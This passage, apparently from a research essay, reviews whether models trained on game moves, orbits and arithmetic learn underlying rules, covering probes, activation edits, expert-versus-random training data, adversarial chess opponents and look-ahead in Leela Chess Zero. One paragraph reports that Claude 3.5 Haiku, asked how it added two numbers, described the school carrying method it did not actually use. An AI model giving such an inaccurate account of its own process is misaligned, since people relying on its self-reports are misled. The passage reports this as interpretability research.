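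2. Give each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all sequences leading to one board share a label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict the labels, using only 100 examples.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
6. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Let $m(x)$ be a copy's prediction for sequence $x$, and $\phi(x)$ the board that $x$ leads to. The probe gives two scores:

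$$R = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$D = 1 - P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

These resemble the earlier measures of compression and distinction. $R$ is high if the copies treat two routes to the same board alike, and $D$ is high if they treat different boards differently. Both are necessary because a model that always predicted 1 would score perfectly on $R$ and zero on $D$. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table gives their results for a transformer and for Mamba, a more recent design that carries a running state from step to step.

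| Network | Same board ($R$) | Different boards ($D$) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no prior training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, no prior training | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello moves | 0.682 | 0.728 |

Both trained networks' top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time. Yet learning to predict moves didn't improve the transformer's $R$ and made its $D$ worse. Even on a toy problem in which a walker moves among five positions in a row, a transformer whose top predictions were always legal scored only 0.483 on $R$ and 0.677 on $D$.

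I would put more weight on $R$ than on $D$. A network with an accurate internal board might still give similar labels to two boards that differ by one disc, which would lower $D$, but it should not give different labels to the same board.

The researchers suggest that the models keep "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. When they trained a model to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but left the legal moves unchanged. The transformer also separated different boards less well when they had the same legal moves (0.458) than when they didn't (0.625).

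Another of their results is more favorable to the models. They labeled every position in a set of games by which player had more discs and trained transformers to predict the label. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't. The first network had clearly learned a lot about the board from predicting moves. The low scores with only 100 examples suggest that it doesn't rely on the board alone when it has so few. This is compatible with the activation edits, which showed it using the board to predict moves.

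### Getting Newton's law by restricting the model

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbital model receives positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring bins are no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. After training, a linear map from the token representations explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Without an accurate representation of positions, a network can't accurately compute distances or the force that depends on them.

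They gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. The network now predicted orbits well, but it didn't represent forces precisely until they limited it to the two most recent positions.

Two positions can be enough because of how Newton's law works over short times. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $M$ is the mass of the sun, then approximately

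$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that is given only $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute something like that last term. The table shows how well linear probes could read forces and the ellipse's parameters from the network's activations.

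| Positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When given a long record, the network fitted a curve to the points, as Kepler did. It used a deeper law, like Newton's, when it was limited to a short record, but its predictions were less accurate because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. This poses a problem for the idea that better prediction leads a model to deeper causes.

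The task was also easier in that $GM$ was the same for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. In the original study, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. A network limited to two positions could work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star is pulling, so it couldn't have solved that version. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't edit the activations, so their results don't show whether the network uses the forces it represents.

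### How language models add

The same question arises for arithmetic in models trained on human text, which contains both correct answers and explanations of how people get them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, chiefly Llama-3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. To find the neurons that mattered for arithmetic, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

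Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of every answer in that range. If another neuron raised the probability of answers ending in 8, the two together would give the biggest boost to 158, 168 and 178, and other neurons could then make 158 the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

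If the model used the school method of working from right to left and carrying, removing one step should ruin nearly every answer that depends on it. Instead, when a heuristic was removed, the others often made up for the loss. The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. It had plenty of relevant heuristics for the problems it got wrong, but on average they favored the correct answer slightly less strongly than they did on problems it got right. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, the same kind of mechanism already accounted for most of its performance at the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, and the researchers found no sign that a different method came first.

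In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses something like a memorized table to find that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as people do when they explain addition. Predicting such explanations is a separate task from predicting sums, so a model can learn to do both well without using the method it describes.

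These heuristics also apply outside problems written as "36 + 59 =". The component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which can be calculated by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers substituted the component for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise reports that arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems relies on a shared set of heuristic neurons. So a rule of thumb can apply quite widely even if it captures only part of a calculation.

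Not everyone accepts that the whole mechanism is a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by combining the two numbers' positions on it. That would be a single method, though not the one people learn at school. Nikankin and colleagues regard similar earlier findings as part of a larger mechanism that includes many other heuristics. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds no consensus on the broader question of whether models reason abstractly or use heuristics, and suggests that they use a mixture.

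The method a model learns also depends on the form of its data. Llama-3-8B reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits that the school method works on. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when numbers span several tokens, models trained on addition have to solve subproblems that lead to circular representations of numbers. When each number is one token, several strategies work, and the training algorithm affects which representation appears. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that developed an explicit representation of the carry when trained on multiplication in a suitable format. The paper attributes the lack of one in large models to data that never required systematic carrying.

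### When a list of rules amounts to the rule

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the game's rules as well as its board. Whether that is right depends on what counts as knowing a rule. If it means getting every case right on an ordinary board, the model's internal organization doesn't matter, and a complete list of the patterns that make moves legal would qualify. Othello-GPT comes close to this standard, and it succeeds even on edited boards that no game could reach. But Cao and colleagues found that the probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58, so its computation as a whole is still an approximation.

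A general procedure can also keep working outside the range that a list covers. The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, while a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help add six-digit numbers. Inside that range, the two may differ noticeably only in rare cases or on a new task, as when the orbital model had to predict forces.

Changing the law of gravity would also distinguish a model that computes the force and uses it to predict motion from one that fits ellipses. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the first model would need to correct only one step, and a few orbits might be enough to learn the correction. The second would have to learn a new family of curves, because planets under such a law don't generally follow ellipses.

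## Whether expert games teach the rules as well as random games do

Random games contain every legal move about equally often, but experts avoid a terrible legal move almost as reliably as an illegal one. A model trained on expert games therefore gains little by treating the two differently. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, one of which gives away the queen, and a model gives that move a probability of one in a million, as if it were illegal. If the players move at random, they play it once in 30 times, and the model's mistake adds about 0.31 nats to its average loss in that position. If they are experts who play it once in 100,000 times, the same mistake adds about 0.00001 nats. Balogh and Jelasity warn that next-move training on high-quality games doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

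Experts also reach fewer kinds of position. A driver who always takes the shortest route never goes around the block, so a log of those routes contains no example of four right turns leading back to the same corner. A model can predict that driver perfectly without representing that fact. But once the model chooses the turns itself, or someone overrules one of its choices, it can end up in situations the log doesn't cover.

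How serious these gaps are depends on who the experts are. Club players lose their queens fairly often, so several million of their games will cover far more of the rules than the same number of grandmaster games.

### Championship games and random games in Othello

Li and colleagues trained a second copy of Othello-GPT on championship games from two online archives. Vafa and colleagues later applied their compression and distinction measures to both copies. (Compression tests whether a model treats two routes to the same board alike, and distinction tests whether it separates different boards.)

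| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | about 112,000 | 20 million |
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest probe error | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction (precision) | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |

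For the last two rows, Vafa and colleagues let each model generate a game but sometimes replaced its move with another legal move chosen at random, which they call a detour. Without detours, both models produced only legal games. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 55% of 60-move games have none, so the championship model must have later made an illegal move in most of the games that had one.

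The championship model still represented much of the board. A probe with one hidden layer read more than 90% of squares correctly from its activations, compared with about 74% from an untrained network's. When Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, the championship model's predictions depended on many squares besides those that made the move legal, unlike the random-game model's. That makes sense for a model that has to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

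The compression score of 0.00 probably makes the championship model look worse than it is. To score a board, Vafa and colleagues took two sequences of moves that lead to it and sampled 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence. The model failed if it gave any move in these continuations a probability below 0.01 after the second sequence. Small fluctuations don't matter for a model of random play, which gives each legal move a probability of around 0.1, but they can cause failures in a model of expert play, which gives many legal moves probabilities close to 0.01. Move order is evidence about who is playing, so even a perfect predictor of expert games could give different probabilities after two routes to the same board. The test boards also came from simulated random games, which are much less familiar to the championship model.

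These objections don't apply to the detour test, which a model passes as long as its top prediction is always legal. The championship model's collapse on that test is real, but the model had nearly 180 times fewer training games, so the collapse might have nothing to do with expertise.

Yuan and Søgaard varied the number of games of each kind, which helps separate the two explanations. The table gives the share of GPT-2's top predictions that were illegal moves when the model was trained from random weights.

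| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| All championship games (about 113,000) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| Nearly 24 million | – | under 0.1% |

The championship games look like the better training data here. With 20,000 training games, all seven models made fewer illegal predictions when trained on championship games than on random ones. With about 113,000 championship games, their error rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.7%, lower than for any of the models trained on two million random games.

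But Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on, and championship games are easier to predict. Strong players choose among a few good moves in fairly familiar positions, so a model can avoid most illegal predictions by predicting a popular move. A fair comparison would train models on equal numbers of championship and random games, then test every model on both. The results still show that dataset size explains most, and perhaps all, of the original gap between 5.17% and 0.01%, but not whether a model trained on 20 million championship games would still predict legal moves after detours.

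Karvonen suspected that the small dataset was to blame and chose chess partly because so many more human games are available. His 16 million games are about 120 times as many as the Othello archives contain, and they were enough for a model to make legal moves almost every time and represent the board accurately. But those results came from ordinary games. When games against Stockfish's weakest setting began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The model's play therefore depends heavily on reaching the kinds of position people reach, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it stopped representing the board accurately. It may have predicted weak moves because the strange opening resembled the play of weak players.

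### Shortest routes and random walks in Manhattan

Driving gives a clearer comparison, because Vafa and colleagues could generate as many routes as they needed. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and placed them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connecting streets. The transformers were trained without the map, on records that each give a start and a destination, then a list of compass directions and a marker for arrival.

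One model learned from the shortest route for each ride. Another learned from the shortest routes under 50 different sets of made-up traffic delays. The third learned from random walks, which start anywhere and take random legal turns for 3 to 100 steps.

| | Shortest routes | With traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
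| Legal top predictions | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe accuracy for current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (precision) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
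| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that weren't in its training data. But when random legal turns replaced a tenth of its choices, it almost never produced a valid route to the destination, even though one always existed.

The amounts of data differ here too, but we can judge how much that matters from the model trained with traffic. It had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and a network 17 times as large, yet it did slightly worse on detours. The random-walk model had a network the same size as the traffic model's and about three times as much training text. It seems very unlikely that tripling the data would raise the success rate at 50% detours from zero to 97% when a tenfold increase had not helped. The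 kind of route must be responsible for most of the difference. This is better evidence than anything in the Othello comparison that models learn the rules poorly from expert records.

The distinction scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat. They compare a model's predictions with every legal route, while a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give most legal turns a probability near zero. The scores also depend on the probability threshold for counting a turn as allowed. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.0001, compression rose from 0.10 to 0.36 for the shortest-route model and from about 0.5 to 0.79 for the random-walk model. No model scored high on all the measures at any threshold.

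Even the random-walk model treated two routes to the same place differently half the time, although it distinguished different places almost perfectly. Its training data contained no expert preferences, so expertise can't be the whole reason models make this error. The shortest-route model made it more often at intersections with more two-way streets, where a driver has more options.

To illustrate the models' errors, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They had a model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of places, then used an algorithm to find streets that would make those routes possible. The algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a model made a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added the false street that let the route continue longest, within limits on the street's length and the number of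 streets leaving one intersection.

The map for the random-walk model had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over several blocks. About 20% of the model's routes between these pairs of locations were invalid. The researchers also drew a map from valid routes after corrupting 20% of them with a random wrong direction. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

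A wrong turn does not necessarily mean that the model represents a particular false street, though. The model may have lost track of its location, and the algorithm that made the drawing adds a street in either case. The same model produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns with random ones. When they instead substituted the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, its routes were valid 93% of the time with half the turns replaced and 51% with three quarters replaced.

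### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that search for a model's weaknesses, which random detours find only by chance. The opponent plays White, always makes legal moves, and tries to reach a position where the model's reply as Black is illegal. One illegal reply proves that the model isn't sound. For each of its legal moves, the strongest version of the opponent finds the illegal reply to which the model would give the highest probability, then plays the move for which that probability is highest.

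They attacked 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. The datasets were three sets of random games, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish against other engines, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used. Each model had 86 million parameters, and they attacked it from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. None of the 24 was sound. The table gives the results for ordinary next-step prediction, including how often a model made an error against an opponent that moved at random.

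| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Games with an error against random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 15% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 11% |

Larger datasets made the models more robust, whatever kind of game they contained. When both datasets had 500,000 games, the model trained on random games was no more robust than the one trained on expert games. A slightly modified version of the strongest attack succeeded every time against both of these models.

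The strongest attack succeeded against the Lichess model in about 38% of games, compared with 97.2% for the model trained on 10 million random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was benefiting from familiar positions, because a model that predicts good moves tends to steer a game back toward the kind it was trained on. They therefore tested it from random legal openings. The attack succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40, and 86.4% after 60. They conclude that the model hasn't captured the abstract rules by which the game moves from one position to the next.

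That would be expected if human games taught the rules only in familiar positions. But the model trained on random games did even worse, at 97.2%, even though it started from openings like those in its training data. The two datasets are also similar in size, at 1.14 billion moves for the Lichess games and 0.97 billion for the random ones. So training on random games is not simply better, at least in chess and at this scale.

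Balogh and Jelasity broke down the 97.2%. The model played an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted that the game was over in 50.2%. Both are mistakes about the rules, but they are different kinds of mistake. If we count only illegal moves, the random-game model did about as well from its usual openings as the Lichess model did from its own.

The length of the games also affects the comparison. Against random moves, games with the Lichess model lasted 50 moves on average, presumably because it often won. Games with the random-game model lasted 107, which gave it about twice as many chances to make an error. Dividing errors by moves gives about 2 errors per 1,000 moves for the Lichess model and 6 for the random-game model. The Lichess model is still better, but by a factor of three instead of six.

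Random chess games may be less useful than random Othello games because chess has many more kinds of position and more complicated rules. An even sample of such a large space contains few examples of any particular situation. The errors fit this explanation. Models trained on random games made most of their errors when moving the king, which must avoid every square an enemy piece attacks, while models trained on large sets of good games had the most trouble with pawns.

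Another of their training methods addresses the difference between bad and illegal moves. The model learns to spread its probability over all the legal moves in each position, instead of predicting the move played. A model trained this way on the Lichess games still made an error in 91% of games against random moves. But the training didn't favor good moves, so its games lasted 132 moves on average, and many models trained like this became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take that sudden failure as evidence against an abstract representation of the board. But the failure may occur because GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each place in a sequence, and no training game adjusted the numbers for places beyond the limit.

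### Whether the attacked models use the board

One of the opponents chose whichever legal move would make a board probe's reading least accurate. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, corrupting that board should make the model play illegal moves. The opponent lowered the probe's accuracy a lot, but it was a poor attack. It succeeded 54% of the time against the model trained on 10 million random games, less often than random moves did. Only 19% of the Lichess model's illegal moves against this opponent were legal on the probe's board, so the last layer usually contained enough information to rule them out.

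Balogh and Jelasity also trained some models to report the board from their last layer while learning to predict moves. The reported boards were almost perfect, with accuracy rounding to 100% for the larger datasets. But from ordinary openings, the strongest attack succeeded against the Lichess version about 35% of the time, only slightly less often than without this added training. Balogh and Jelasity concluded from this result and the unrelated directions described earlier that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the models.

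These probes read only the last layer, so the models may still use a representation of the board in their middle layers. Some of the researchers' data also points the other way. When the Lichess models started from 60 random moves, training on the board reduced the error rate against random moves from 49.5% to 34.3% and the success rate of the strongest attack from 86.4% to 79.7%. With only one model of each kind, these differences could be chance, but they suggest that a better representation of the board may help most in unfamiliar positions.

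### A rule that the training games never show

In the datasets so far, expert play makes some situations rare. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed one situation entirely by training models on games with no checks. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and they must end the attack at once by moving the king, blocking the attacker or capturing it. After training, the models were shown positions with a check.

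One test used pairs of boards and two moves, with one move legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. A model that ranked moves without regard to the board would never rank the legal move higher on both boards. A model with 9.7 million parameters did so for 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so for 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained on all games. The first two models had learned a good part of the rule without any examples of it. Some of this may come from a related rule that the games do show, that a king never steps onto a square under attack.

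In another experiment, the games included checks, but the model was not trained to predict the replies to them. When at least two replies were legal, the one the model rated most likely was the move actually played 64% of the time, close to the 68% for a fully trained model. But the model also assigned about half of its total probability to moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. The experiment had deliberately produced the same gap between bad and illegal moves, since the model had learned what a sensible reply looks like but not that the other moves are forbidden.

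After replies to check were added back to the training data, models reached the target level of skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needs, or 3–7.5% if one includes some preparatory training that contained no such replies. Relatively few games from unusual positions might therefore supply much of what expert records leave out.

Those games would have to cover the right cases, though. Nothing can block a check from a knight, because knights jump over other pieces. When Marosi and Antal trained a small model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves in such positions rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where the only legal reply was to block, that probability fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. The model evidently had not learned a general rule that a player in check must get out of it.

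### Models that receive the position

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) report a more favorable result in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Following the method of Ruoss and colleagues, they trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose the move that Stockfish rates best, using positions from about 10 million Lichess games. Before training, they removed every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or one where a side has two bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones.

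| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model had trained only on excellent moves, yet it nearly always followed the rules in positions that its training had excluded. Its four illegal moves in the puzzles all involved a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its own king. But 342 puzzle positions had such a piece, so the model usually followed even this rule.

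But the model receives the position as a line of text that gives the contents of every square. Othello-GPT and the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity attacked receive only the moves, so they have to work out the position before they can apply any rule to it. The new result concerns which moves are legal on a given board. It isn't evidence about whether imitation teaches a model how moves change the board, because other software updates the board after every move.

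A model that receives the position also has an advantage in unfamiliar games. Two routes to the same position give it almost the same input, so it treats them alike almost automatically, even if one included a detour twenty moves earlier. However, its input doesn't show which positions have occurred before, so it can blunder into draws by repetition. A plausible reading of the two chess studies is that models trained on good play learn fairly general rules for moving the pieces, and that their errors in strange games come largely from tracking the pieces incorrectly. The comparison is loose, because this model was three times as large as the ones that Balogh and Jelasity attacked, and no opponent was searching for its weak points.

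The model was worse at choosing good moves in unfamiliar positions than at choosing legal ones. The agreement with Stockfish in the table understates its play in some cases, because a starting position has many good moves and matching Stockfish's exact choice is partly luck. Full games are a better test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in a six-player tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. Against people and programs on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were similar, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human opponents also depend on memorized openings and so lose as much from the shuffle as the model does, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in either game.

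In the Horde variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The model still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it came last in its tournament, which used a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. Black's goal is different from anything in its training, but it did somewhat better on that side, probably because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too.

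## Whether chess models learn how players choose their moves

A grandmaster and a beginner will often choose different moves in the same position, so a good predictor of human games also needs information about the players. That information could be as crude as an estimate of their rating or as detailed as the lines of play they considered. Researchers have found rating estimates inside a model trained on human games. The best evidence that a model can represent something like the lines a player considered comes from a network that learned from a search program.

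### Estimating a player's strength

Karvonen's chess models didn't receive the players' ratings, but they could infer something about skill from the moves. Suppose half of all players are weak and blunder on one move in 10, while the other half are strong and blunder on one in 100. Before a player has moved, the chance of a blunder is 5.5%. After one blunder, the odds are ten to one that the player is weak, and the chance that the next move is also a blunder rises to 9.2%. A model can therefore lower its loss by keeping an estimate of each player's skill.

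Karvonen used linear probes to look for an estimate of player skill in the model's activations. The first probe predicted White's Elo rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range would usually be close. He then trained probes only to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. They were right 90.5% of the time on the larger trained model and 69.3% on an untrained one.

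To test whether the model uses this estimate, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players and took the difference. He also obtained a skill direction from the probe. Adding or subtracting such a direction changed how often the larger model beat Stockfish's weakest setting:

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
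| Ordinary | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses after subtraction are weak evidence by themselves, because many disturbances would make a model play worse. The jump from 16.7% to 43.2% is harder to explain as the effect of a disturbance, and it supports the idea that the model did badly after random openings because it was predicting weak players.

So a model can learn something about players from their moves alone. But a player's rating only summarizes how well they play. It doesn't show which moves they considered or why they rejected one, and a model could estimate it from how often the player blunders.

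### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Chess players often choose a move by look-ahead, which means representing later moves and using them to decide on the present one. For example, White might give up a knight on g6 because Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, after which White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. A network could instead find the knight move with a heuristic, such as that sacrifices near an exposed king often work.

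In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tried to tell these apart in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. They studied only the network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. On its own, the network has a Lichess rating of over 2600. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test one square at a time.

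They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version of the network could not, which left about 22,500. They counted each player's turn as a move, so in the example the knight sacrifice is the first move and the checkmate is the third.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed board. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The other important squares, as expected, were the one they had changed and the one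 where the first move lands. Among the remaining 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between squares. The researchers found that one head in layer 12 often carries some of this information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. This connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also identify the third move from the activations 92% of the time.

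Together these results are good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position. Their selection of puzzles also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

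Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move, the player's own fourth turn, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe could predict that move's landing square only poorly from the network, though better than from an untrained one. The network also represents more than one line of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the alternative, as we would expect if it compares lines.

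It is less clear that this is a general method of search. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. In puzzles where the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head has much effect. But Cruz found signs that the third, fifth and seventh moves depend on similar mechanisms, as they would if Leela used a reusable procedure. Leela may well have several forms of look-ahead, each suited to a common kind of tactic.

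### When the network finds a move and plays another

Even a network that looks ahead may not play a winning move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the end. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

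The look-ahead still seemed to work. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles, the squares of future moves were still unusually important, and probes could still read those moves. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly shifted toward safe moves over aggressive ones. When the researchers edited the activations to counter this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

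Most of these puzzles have an aggressive solution, so a push toward aggression would help regardless of how the network had originally found the right move. The edit is therefore better evidence of what suppressed the move than of how the network found it. Still, in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move. A rule of thumb that sacrifices usually fail had apparently outweighed a correct calculation.

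*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), follows a single decision in more detail. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A Leela network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. The researchers broke down the network's computation into learned features, many of which correspond to recognizable facts about the board, and edited them one at a time.

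Some features represent what a player would check. One marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its signal to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. Another detects White's pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the mate, yet removing that feature raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute this effect to the model giving too much weight to defense. A program that searched even one move ahead would have found the mate with or without the g2 pawn.

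On average, the 100 features that most influenced the network's top move overlapped by about 7% with the 100 that most influenced its second choice. The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely separately and in parallel, whereas a person usually has to examine them one after another. These results come from one network, and many of its features have no clear interpretation.

### What Leela learned from

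Leela's developers trained it on games it played against itself rather than on human games. As Sandmann and colleagues describe, a tree search chooses each move in these games. The network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning in the positions the search reaches. The search visits some moves more often than others, and the network is trained to predict each move's share of the visits. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search produces better training data.

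Leela therefore does learn by predicting an expert, but the expert is a search program that uses Leela's own network. Every choice in the data results from an explicit comparison of future positions, and the visit counts also show how much the search explored each alternative. A human game record contains only one move per position. The player may have calculated it carefully, played it from memory or guessed, and the log loss rewards a model for predicting it even if it was a blunder. Look-ahead in Leela shows that a transformer can learn to represent future moves without being programmed to, but it is weak evidence that predicting people has the same effect.

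### Copying an engine that searches

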